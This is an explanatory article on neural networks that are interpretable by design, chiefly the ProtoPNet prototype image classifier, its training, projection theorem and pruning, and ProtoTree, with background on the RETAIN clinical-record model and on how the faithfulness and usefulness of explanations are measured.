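# Deep networks with built-in explanations: prototype image classifiers, the RETAIN model for clinical records, and their accuracy

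## What it means to build an explanation into a network

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights in those layers, often millions of them. A person can learn almost nothing from the weights about why the network labeled one photograph a sparrow and the next a finch. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, write that no easily discernible logic connects the data about a case to such a model's decision. A network with no built-in explanation is called an opaque network, or black box.

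Researchers can train an opaque network and then use a separate method to explain its output, which gives a post-hoc explanation. They can instead build a network that is interpretable by design, meaning that people can read its own computation as the explanation. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, and RETAIN, a model that predicts disease from medical records, are both interpretable by design.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Plenty of software doesn't need it, and they give postal code sorting as an example. They argue that the need arises when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system, and so cannot simply measure whether they got it. A hospital, for example, cannot list in advance every way a diagnostic model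 might fail, but it can examine the reasons given for a particular diagnosis, provided they reflect how the model actually reached it.

### One photograph and one patient record

The bird dataset CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, including the clay-colored sparrow. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered them from the photo-sharing site Flickr, about 60 for most species, as described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Paid online workers marked a box around each bird, the positions of 15 body parts, and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly color. Many sparrow species look so alike that even expert birdwatchers struggle to tell them apart, and the group's best result in 2011 on uncropped photographs was 10.3% correct. Researchers usually train on 5,994 of the images and test on the other 5,794, as in *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via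 Region Grouping* (2020). The dataset's web page, *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* (2011), warns that some images also appear in ImageNet, the large collection used for many networks' initial training, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

Suppose an opaque network labels the photograph correctly. A common post-hoc explanation is the saliency map, a heat map that shows how strongly the species score $S_c$ responds to a tiny change in each pixel $x_i$, measured by $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$. Jin and colleagues point out that the map cannot separate evidence for the species from evidence against it, because the formula keeps only the size of the change. Another method covers part of the picture and records how far the network's confidence falls. If the heat map is bright over the head, the viewer learns that the head mattered but has to guess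 which of its features did.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs and predicts a species from the weighted sum of the resulting scores. The explanation "This head looks like that clay-colored sparrow's head" therefore refers to a score that was used in the prediction.

In the medical case, the input is an electronic health record (EHR), which lists a patient's dated visits with codes for the diagnoses, drugs and procedures at each. For example, a doctor might record hypertension at the first visit, a surgeon might remove the appendix at the second, and a doctor might diagnose type 2 diabetes and prescribe metformin at the third. The task is to predict from these visits whether the patient will develop heart failure. Real records are much longer. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues,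 2016) used data on 263,683 patients of the California provider Sutter Health, who averaged 54 visits each and about three codes per visit. Records can also include laboratory values, mix several coding systems and have irregular gaps between events, as *X-FEMR* (2026) describes.

A post-hoc method could delete the metformin code, rerun an opaque network, and report how much the predicted risk changed. RETAIN's own calculation instead gives every code in every visit a contribution, and the score behind the prediction is the sum of these contributions and a constant.

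The case for building an explanation into a network rests on doubts about post-hoc methods. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, argue that it may be easy to produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one classification, none of which gives the correct reason for it. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of networks that descend from ProtoPNet, add that post-hoc methods only approximate the model. Both objections are sound, but neither proves that a built-in explanation is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted", and want researchers to test such models in the same way as post-hoc methods.

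### From pixels and codes to a prediction

Image classifiers of this family start with a convolutional network, which uses filters, or small grids of weights. The network multiplies each weight in a filter by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, stores the sum, and repeats this at the next position until it has covered the image. One filter might give high sums on vertical edges, another on a certain shade of brown. Later layers apply filters to the sums from earlier layers, so they can respond to larger patterns, and the grid of sums shrinks along the way. In Chen and colleagues' bird experiments, the input has 224 by 224 pixels and the output grid has 7 by 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds a vector (a list of numbers) of length 128, 256 or 512, called a latent patch. The grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so a cell at the upper right corresponds roughly to the upper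 right of the picture. The network that produces the grid is called the backbone, and researchers usually use one already trained on ImageNet.

Medical codes must be converted into numbers before a network can use them. Choi and colleagues grouped the codes in their data into 615 kinds and wrote each visit as a list of 615 zeros and ones, with a one for each kind of code present. An embedding replaces this long list, which is mostly zeros, with a shorter vector of learned numbers. In RETAIN, every code has its own learned vector, and a visit's embedding is the sum of the vectors of its codes. According to the review *Deep Learning in Hematology*, a good embedding gives similar medical concepts similar vectors.

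The order of visits also matters, and in 2016 the usual model for sequences was the recurrent network. It processes the visits one at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, which it recomputes at each visit from the previous state and the new embedding. After 54 visits, the hidden state combines information from the whole history. This helps the network predict but makes its predictions hard to explain, because nobody can easily isolate what the hypertension code at the first visit contributed.

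Attention is a way of weighting the items in a sequence. It became prominent in machine translation, where compressing a whole sentence into one vector worked poorly. Before producing each word, the network computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for every word $i$ of the original sentence and forms the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{h}_i$ of the vectors $\mathbf{h}_i$ that represent those words. In a clinical record the items are visits, and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would let one visit dominate the prediction. Much of the argument over models like RETAIN is about whether these weights should be read as measures of importance.

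At the end of a classifier stands one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits $v_1, \dots, v_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v_k)}{\sum_{k'=1}^{K} \exp(v_{k'})}$$

The softmax function converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three sparrow species into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each one-point lead in the logit multiplies the odds of one species over another by about 2.7. Attention weights often come from softmax too, which is why they sum to one.

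Researchers usually evaluate bird classifiers by accuracy, the share of test photographs that the network labels correctly. Accuracy is misleading for a disease that most patients do not have. If 5 patients in 100 develop heart failure, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 95% accurate but misses every case. Medical papers therefore tend to report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

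### Faithful, understandable, useful

People who praise an explanation may mean that it is true of the model, that a person can understand it, or that a person makes better decisions with it. Papers often conflate these qualities, but an explanation can have one without the others.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges can rate only plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead that clinician to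 rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

Faithfulness is harder to test than to define. One standard test, sufficiency, keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names and checks that the prediction stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those parts and checks that the prediction weakens. Suppose a model predicts heart failure whenever a record contains hypertension or diabetes, and a patient has both. An explanation that names only hypertension does well on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because the model still predicts heart failure from the diabetes code. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third based on small changes to the input, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Anyone who claims that an explanation is faithful therefore needs to say which test they used.

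Only experiments with people can settle whether a person understands an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose forward simulation, in which participants see an input and its explanation and try to predict the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 200 people. Each participant saw curves with a highlighted stretch and guessed which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The researchers had built the curves, so they knew which stretch decided the class and could shift the highlight off it by a fixed amount. When the highlight was fully correct, participants predicted 69% of the decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. When it overlapped the true stretch by only 55%, participants predicted 52.5%. Faithfulness therefore helps understanding but does not guarantee it. Even among the 51 people with fully correct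 highlights, many stayed near chance, and only 14 could say afterwards what pattern the AI had used.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heat map marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that mark content words and would do better at their task, although the maps don't reflect how the model works. Explanations can also lead users to accept mistakes. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people, described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), participants who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations even when these were wrong. For a medical model, the most direct evidence would come from comparing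 doctors' diagnoses with and without the explanation, but such trials are expensive.

### Reasoning from examples

ProtoPNet draws on case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that is older than deep learning and solves a new problem by finding similar ones that someone has already solved. Studies of how people make decisions inspired this approach. Experienced fire officers, for instance, match a fire to a typical case and do what usually works in such cases.

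*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) applies this idea to a statistical model that sorts data into clusters. The model describes each cluster by a prototype, which is a real item from the data, and the few features that make it typical. Given a set of recipes, it formed a chili cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients. To test understanding, Kim and colleagues asked 24 people to assign recipes to clusters. Participants got 85.9% right when they saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype, and 71.3% right when they saw each cluster's most characteristic ingredients from a standard topic model. Yet they expressed no preference for the prototypes, so people may be poor judges of which explanation helps them more.

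Li and colleagues built prototypes into a neural network. Their model has an encoder, which compresses an image of a handwritten digit from 784 pixels to a vector of 40 numbers, and it learns 15 prototypes, each also a vector of 40 numbers. To classify a digit, the network measures the squared distance from the digit's vector to every prototype, takes weighted sums of the distances, and applies softmax. For one handwritten 6, the three nearest prototypes were all sixes.

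People can see that these prototypes are sixes because the network also contains a decoder, which is trained to turn codes back into images. The decoder draws each prototype, which is otherwise only a learned vector. Two added terms in the training objective keep the drawings recognizable. One pulls every prototype toward some training image, and the other pulls every training image toward some prototype. When Li and colleagues removed both terms in an experiment on pictures of cars, the drawings stopped resembling cars.

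The decoder works on digits and simple car renderings, but Chen and colleagues report that it fails to produce realistic images for natural photographs. Without those images, people cannot see the prototypes, so the prototypes do not explain anything. Each prototype in Li's network also stands for a whole image, so it cannot represent a similarity between two heads or two wings. ProtoPNet drops the decoder and ties each prototype to part of an actual training photograph. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist now at Duke University, is an author of all three papers.

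### The expected price in accuracy

Jin and colleagues describe a conventional view that there is a trade-off between a model's interpretability and its performance. Regression models and decision trees are easy to interpret but often predict less well than deep networks. Choi and colleagues open the RETAIN paper with the same "common belief" and offer a reason why it holds for medical records: the interpretable models use totals, such as how often each code occurs, and ignore the order of events. Recurrent networks take the order into account but are hard to interpret.

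Some early results already went against the belief. Li and colleagues' network labeled 99.22% of test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. On the cars it scored 93.5% against 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. Digits are an easy task, though, and RETAIN and ProtoPNet were built for harder ones. Choi and colleagues reported that RETAIN's accuracy in predicting heart failure was comparable to that of recurrent networks, and Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds and cars was comparable to that of the equivalent opaque networks. Whether accuracy counts as comparable depends on the baseline. For prototype networks, the natural baseline is the same backbone trained on the same data without the interpretable layer.

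## How ProtoPNet classifies an image and learns its prototypes

ProtoPNet adds its own layers after the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier, called the backbone. For the bird experiments, Chen and colleagues used six backbones from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, all pretrained on ImageNet. The added layers are two small convolutional layers, a prototype layer, and a final layer that computes one logit for each species. The small convolutional layers have 1 by 1 filters, so they combine the numbers within each grid cell without using numbers from neighboring cells. After the second of these layers, a sigmoid function maps every number to between 0 and 1.

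### From a photograph to 200 logits

The convolutional layers turn a photograph, cropped around the bird, into the 7 by 7 grid of latent patches. The prototype layer holds 2,000 prototypes, 10 for each of the 200 species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. The network can therefore subtract any prototype $\mathbf{p}_j$ from any patch $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ and add up the squared differences to get the squared distance between them, $d^2 = \|\tilde{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2$. With 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes, it computes 98,000 squared distances for every photograph.

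A small distance means a close match, so the network converts each distance into a similarity score that grows as the distance shrinks:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. *This Looks Like Those* (2023), a later paper on the same family of networks, explains that it avoids numerical overflow. Without it, a patch identical to a prototype would make the network divide by zero. The constant also caps the score at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is about 9.2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The formula then gives these values:

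| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score never quite reaches zero, so even a prototype that resembles nothing in the photograph adds a little to the total.

At this point every prototype has 49 scores, one for each cell of the grid. Laid out in the shape of the grid, they form an activation map, which shows where in the photograph the prototype matches best. The network keeps only the highest of the 49:

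$$s_j = \max_{1 \le c \le 49} \; \log\frac{d_{cj}^2 + 1}{d_{cj}^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $d_{cj}$ is the distance between the latent patch in cell $c$ and prototype $j$.

Taking the maximum similarity discards the position of the match. A head prototype scores the same whether the matching patch is at the upper right or the lower left of the photograph, and a second good match elsewhere does not raise the score.

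The final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up, separately for each species $k$:

$$L_k = \sum_{j=1}^{2000} w_{kj}\, s_j$$

With 200 species, this layer has 400,000 weights, of which only 2,000 connect a prototype to its own species. The layer has no constant term, so each logit is a weighted sum of similarity scores. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Elhadri and colleagues list three reasons why researchers consider this network inherently interpretable: the decision layer is a simple linear model, the decision uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The network's architecture guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network learns.

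### A sparrow and a woodpecker

Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. One prototype comes from the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and it best matches a patch at the upper right of the photograph, with a score of 3.954. Another comes from the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species, and its best match scores 1.447. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31. The Brewer's sparrow head is therefore about four times as far from its best match, although the scores differ by a factor of less than three.

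After the weighted sum, the clay-colored sparrow's logit is 27.895. The diagram also shows the logits of four other birds: 5.662 for the cardinal, 5.443 for the common yellowthroat, 5.030 for the black-footed albatross and 4.738 for the indigo bunting. A logit of about 5 can come from ten poor matches, because a prototype still scores about 0.5 at a squared distance of about 1.5. The albatross's logit therefore doesn't mean that the network found albatross-like features in the sparrow. Only the differences between logits affect the classification. The diagram omits the logit of the Brewer's sparrow, the species that the network is most likely to confuse with the clay-colored sparrow.

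For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the paper prints more of the arithmetic. It shows three prototypes of the correct species and three of the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Prototype's species | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
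| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The red-bellied woodpecker scores 32.736 points in total and the red-cockaded woodpecker scores 16.886. After softmax, this difference of 15.85 gives odds of more than seven million to one in favor of the red-bellied woodpecker. The three matches shown for the red-bellied woodpecker contribute 16.9 of its 32.7 points, so about half of the score comes from prototypes that the reader does not see. An explanation that shows only the best matches therefore accounts for only part of the logit, although it describes those matches correctly.

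People can read a wrong prediction in the same way. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the network mistakes a Wilson's warbler for a prothonotary warbler, scoring the wrong class 18.7 and the correct one 16.0. The score sheet shows that the bird's wing matched prothonotary wing prototypes, and that one prothonotary head prototype scored higher than two of the Wilson's warbler head prototypes. A person can see from the sheet which comparisons went wrong, but not why the backbone placed those heads so close together.

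### Learning where the prototypes should be

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the species labels in CUB-200-2011 and used the box around each bird to crop the photographs. They did not use the dataset's body-part positions, so the training data did not identify any part of a bird as a head or a wing. Each species has only about 30 training photographs. In an early version of the work, the researchers rotated, skewed, sheared, distorted and flipped these to make about 1,200 per species.

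Training starts with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small batch of images and nudges the network's numbers in the direction that lowers a measure of error. It adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together and leaves the final layer fixed. The quantity to lower is

$$\text{CrossEntropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

Cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, is large when the network gives the correct species a low probability. The cluster cost (Clst) and the separation cost (Sep) shape the distances between patches and prototypes, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each cost.

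Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between prototype $j$ and whichever latent patch of training image $i$ lies closest to it. Let $y_i$ be the species in image $i$, and $O_k$ the set of ten prototypes that belong to species $k$. For $n$ training images, the cluster cost is

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\; \min_{j \in O_{y_i}} D_{ij}$$

For each image, the formula finds the closest pair of a patch and a prototype of the image's own species. Lowering the cost pulls that pair together. The separation cost does the opposite for the prototypes of all other species:

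$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\; \min_{j \notin O_{y_i}} D_{ij}$$

Because of the minus sign, the cost falls as the distance grows, so training pushes the closest foreign prototype and the image's patches apart.

Suppose a training photograph of a clay-colored sparrow is at a squared distance of 0.019 from the nearest prototype of its own species. The nearest prototype of any other species belongs to the Brewer's sparrow, at a squared distance of 0.31. Before averaging, the photograph contributes 0.019 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost. Training can lower the total by bringing the photograph closer to the clay-colored sparrow prototype or by moving it away from the Brewer's sparrow prototype. The separation cost discourages prototypes of features that two species share. If a clay-colored sparrow prototype represented a plain brown belly, photographs of other brown-bellied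 birds would be close to it and raise the separation cost.

For each image, the cluster and separation costs each act only on the closest pair of patch and prototype. The training objective of Li and colleagues' digit network also had a term that pulled every prototype toward some training image, but ProtoPNet's objective has no such term. If a prototype is never the nearest of its species' ten for any image, the cluster cost doesn't pull it toward any patch, and only the cross-entropy term can keep it near real patches.

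The choice of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ matters. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, adapted ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant breast masses, and tried cluster coefficients of 0.6 to 0.9 and separation coefficients of 0.05 to 0.1 in magnitude, so the cluster cost had at least six times the weight. These and the other settings under study gave 2,592 possible combinations, of which Carloni tried 30 at random. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, including Alina Barnett and Cynthia Rudin of the original ProtoPNet team, report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that prototype networks have been difficult to train because they are so sensitive to such settings. Carloni also points out that the original experiments used the same images to choose the best model and to measure its accuracy, which tends to overstate accuracy.

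During gradient descent, the final layer has a weight of 1 between each prototype and its own species and −0.5 between each prototype and every other species. Chen and colleagues explain that a match with a foreign prototype then lowers the probability of the correct species, so the network has to learn a latent space where such matches are rare. The effect of the negative weights is easy to work out. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the ten scores for species $k$, and $T$ the sum of all 2,000 scores. Then

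$$L_k = S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T$$

The term $0.5\,T$ is the same for every species, so it cancels in the softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits. Weights of 1 and −0.5 therefore give the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0. The negative weights make training stricter by increasing the differences between the species' logits, but they never change which species has the highest logit.

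### Projection, and what "looks like that" means

When gradient descent ends, each prototype is a list of up to 512 numbers that need not match any part of any photograph. A person could look up the closest training patch and treat it as a picture of the prototype, but the network would be comparing the test image with something slightly different. Projection removes the difference. It replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same species:

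$$\mathbf{p}_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{\tilde{\mathbf{z}} \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \|\tilde{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{p}_j\|_2^2$$

The set $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains all latent patches from the training images of the prototype's species. About 30 photographs with 49 patches each give roughly 1,470 candidates. The published code, *ProtoPNet* by Chen, Li and colleagues, trains on altered copies of the photographs but projects prototypes onto patches from the originals, so no prototype comes from a skewed or flipped image.

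After projection, each prototype is the vector of a patch from a training photograph, so the network measures the distance between a test patch and that training patch. "This looks like that" then describes a step in the calculation, in which the backbone gives the two patches nearly the same vector and the network adds points as a result. Chen and colleagues contrast this with attention models, which highlight important regions of an image. Researchers could search an attention model afterwards for the training patches that most strongly activate one of its filters, but those patches play no part in the prediction. In ProtoPNet, the backbone determines which vectors are close, so two patches with similar vectors may not look alike to a person.

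The claim also holds only while the convolutional layers stay fixed after projection. If further training changed them, the source photograph would produce a different vector, and the prototype would no longer equal it. Carloni notes that researchers can repeat the stages several times. In that case, another projection has to follow each further round of gradient descent.

Sometimes two prototypes of one species come from the same patch. In an example with a common tern, the second and third best matches are the same prototype, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues see no problem, because people can treat the pair as one prototype with a weight of 2.646. The arithmetic is right, but someone reading the explanation may count one resemblance as two. Because of these duplicates, a trained network can also have fewer than 2,000 distinct prototypes.

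### Fitting the final layer

Projection shifts the prototypes, and the weights of 1 and −0.5 were only a starting point. Training therefore ends with a new fit of the final layer, while the backbone and the prototypes stay as they are:

$$\min_{w}\; \text{CrossEntropy} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{200}\; \sum_{j \notin O_k} |w_{kj}|$$

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight between a prototype and a species other than its own, which drives most of these weights toward zero. It does not penalize weights between a prototype and its own species. Only these two sets of weights can change now, and the logits are a linear function of them. This makes the problem convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

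Chen and colleagues want the foreign weights near zero to avoid reasoning by elimination, such as "this is a sparrow because it contains nothing typical of a woodpecker". This also shortens explanations, because with foreign weights at zero, ten matches account for a whole logit instead of all 2,000. Removing the negative weights need not reduce accuracy, since weights of 1.5 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as before. The fit can then improve on those probabilities by giving useful prototypes more weight, as it did for the red-bellied woodpecker's head.

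### Drawing a prototype

A prototype is a vector, so people need a picture of it. To make one, Chen and colleagues run the source photograph through the network again and compute the prototype's 7 by 7 activation map. They enlarge the map to 224 by 224 values, one for each pixel, by interpolating between the grid points. They then draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the pixels with the top 5% of values, and show its contents as the prototype. They also draw a box around the matching region of the test photograph.

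The percentile rule sets a minimum area for each box. Five percent of 50,176 pixels is about 2,500, or a 50-by-50 square, while one grid cell covers only 32 by 32 pixels. If the bright pixels form a long shape or lie in separate spots, the rectangle grows to include the pixels between them. The rule is relative to each photograph, so weak and strong matches both get boxes and differ only in their scores. Enlarging the map also assumes that each cell reflects the pixels at its own position, which other researchers have disputed.

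### Pruning background prototypes

The training objective does not require prototypes to show any part of a bird. Chen and colleagues show one photograph of a downy woodpecker whose nearest prototypes are patches of green background from photographs of a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. They acknowledge that such prototypes help a little, because green leaves suggest a woodland bird rather than a seabird. But many species live in the woods, so these prototypes can also cause mistakes.

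The method for removing background prototypes relies on the species labels. For each prototype, it finds the nearest latent patches in the training set and checks which species they come from. A prototype of a distinctive wing mostly has neighbors from its own species, while a prototype of leaves has neighbors from many. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, applied this rule by removing a prototype if fewer than three of its six nearest neighbors belonged to its own species.

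In their ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone, the rule removed 666 of the 2,000 prototypes. Accuracy on cropped birds fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, and refitting the final layer raised it to 78.0%. The drop shows that the network had been using those prototypes. Part of the drop probably occurred because a species that loses seven prototypes has a much lower maximum score than one that loses none, which new weights can correct. The recovery suggests that the remaining prototypes carry nearly all of the useful information.

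The pruning rule measures how mixed the classes of a prototype's nearest patches are, and background is only one possible cause of mixing. The rule would keep a patch of open sea that appears behind one species of albatross and few other birds, and it could remove a real wing pattern that several flycatchers share. Pruning makes it more likely that a prototype shows part of a bird, but someone still has to check the images.

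### How much the projection theorem guarantees

Projection changes the prototypes after the network has learned to use them, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does not. Take an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let $\mathbf{p}$ be its value before projection and $\mathbf{a}$ its value afterwards, and let $\mathbf{z}$ be the image's nearest latent patch to $\mathbf{p}$. The theorem makes these assumptions:

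- The patch $\mathbf{z}$ is also the image's nearest patch to $\mathbf{a}$.
- There is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 that limits how far the prototypes move. For the correct species, $\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{p}\| \le (\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\,\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|$ and $\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\| \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$. For every other species, $\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{p}\| \le \theta\,\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\| - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
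- Every species has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 to its own species and 0 to all others.

Projection can then lower the correct species' logit, or raise any other, by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

If the top two logits are at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ apart, the prediction stays the same.

The guarantee is that small movements of the prototypes do not overturn confident predictions, but it requires a large gap between the top two logits. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ equals $2 + \delta - \delta^2$, which is above 2 for every allowed $\delta$ and peaks at 2.25. With 10 prototypes per species, $\Delta_{\max}$ therefore lies between about 6.9 and 8.1, so the gap must be at least about 13.9, rising to about 16.2 at the least favorable $\delta$.

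The woodpecker's lead of 15.85 falls inside this range, and it comes from an example chosen to show the network working well. The example's weights are also larger than the theorem allows, and setting just the six printed weights to 1 cuts the lead to about 14.1. Leads between look-alike species fall well short of the threshold. Chen and colleagues describe a common tern whose logit is only just above that of the black tern. The theorem gives no guarantee for such an image, even though a small shift of the prototypes is most likely to change the prediction when the logits are close.

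The theorem also sets strict limits on how far prototypes may move. A prototype of a wrong species may move at most about a fifth of its distance to the image's nearest patch, whatever the value of $\delta$. For the correct species, the allowed movement shrinks as the match gets closer, so the theorem is hardest to apply to the best matches. It excludes the training photographs that supply the prototypes. For such a photograph, $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ are the same patch, so the prototype moves the whole distance to $\mathbf{z}$, but the theorem permits at most 41% of it. This exclusion is harmless in itself, because the photograph's score for that prototype rises to the maximum of 9.2.

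The theorem also assumes zero weights between species, but those weights are −0.5 when projection first takes place. The guarantee still holds because weights of 1 and −0.5 rank the species in the same order as weights of 1 and 0. However, the logit gaps are 1.5 times as large, so the threshold rises from 13.9 to about 20.8. The theorem doesn't cover the later fit of the final layer, which changes the weights and can change predictions.

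The oddest feature of the bound is that it stays near 6.9 even as $\delta$ approaches zero and the prototypes hardly move, when the logits should hardly change either. The cause lies in the proof. *ProtoPShare* (2020), which merges similar prototypes of different species, uses the same bound and spells out the steps. Write $d_p$ and $d_a$ for the distances from $\mathbf{z}$ to the prototype before and after the change. The loss in one prototype's score is

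$$\log\left(\frac{d_p^2+1}{d_a^2+1}\cdot\frac{d_a^2+\varepsilon}{d_p^2+\varepsilon}\right)$$

The proof bounds the left fraction by $2-\delta$ and the right fraction by $1+\delta$, then multiplies the bounds. But the left fraction exceeds 1 only if the prototype moves closer to the patch, and the right fraction exceeds 1 only if it moves away, so they cannot both exceed 1. When the prototype moves away, the left fraction is below 1 and the loss is at most $\log(1+\delta)$, which approaches zero as $\delta$ does.

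For $\delta = 0.1$, this reasoning limits the correct species' loss to about 0.95 points over ten prototypes, compared with 7.4 in the theorem. A similar calculation limits any other species' gain to about 1.0. A lead of about 2 points would then be enough, whereas the theorem requires 14.7. Many more predictions could qualify, but only if the prototypes move by no more than about 5% of their distance to the image's patches. Chen and colleagues say that the cluster cost assures small movements, but it cannot do so for every prototype, because for each image it reduces only the distance to the nearest one. The surest check is to run the test images through the network before and after projection and count the predictions that change.

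## How later prototype networks changed the design

ProtoPNet's explanations are long because it uses 2,000 bird prototypes, and several of a species' ten prototypes often show the same body part. Most later designs are meant to shorten the explanation or make its parts more distinct. Elhadri and colleagues surveyed 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the number and quality of prototypes were still the main open problem.

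### The decision layer

ProtoTree replaces ProtoPNet's weighted sum with a binary decision tree. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, put one prototype $\mathbf{p}$ at each branching point. The network finds the image's nearest latent patch $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^*$ and sends the image to the right with weight

$$\exp(-\|\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^* - \mathbf{p}\|)$$

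and to the left with the remaining weight. At a distance of 0.1, about 90% of the weight goes right, meaning "present". At a distance of 2, about 14% does. During training the image travels down every branch at once, so that gradient descent can adjust the whole tree. The weight that reaches a leaf is the product of the weights along its path, and the prediction averages the leaves' species probabilities by these weights.

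A ProtoTree of height 9 starts with 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either name one species or spread their probability almost evenly over all 200. Pruning the leaves that favor no species reduces the number of prototypes to about 202. At test time the network can base its prediction on a single path, the one to the most probable leaf, which has about eight tests on average. This gives the same answer as the full tree for 99.9% of test images. The tree can identify a scarlet tanager, for example, by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. ProtoTree relies on such reasoning by elimination, which ProtoPNet's training discourages.

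The short path makes each test more important, because one wrong branch can rule out the correct species, whereas in a weighted sum good matches can outweigh a bad one. Nauta and colleagues also found that prototypes near the root were sometimes less clear than those near the leaves, probably because a single patch there has to divide all the species into two groups. Some prototypes showed background rather than the bird. One tree used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, which the training photographs usually show against sky or water.

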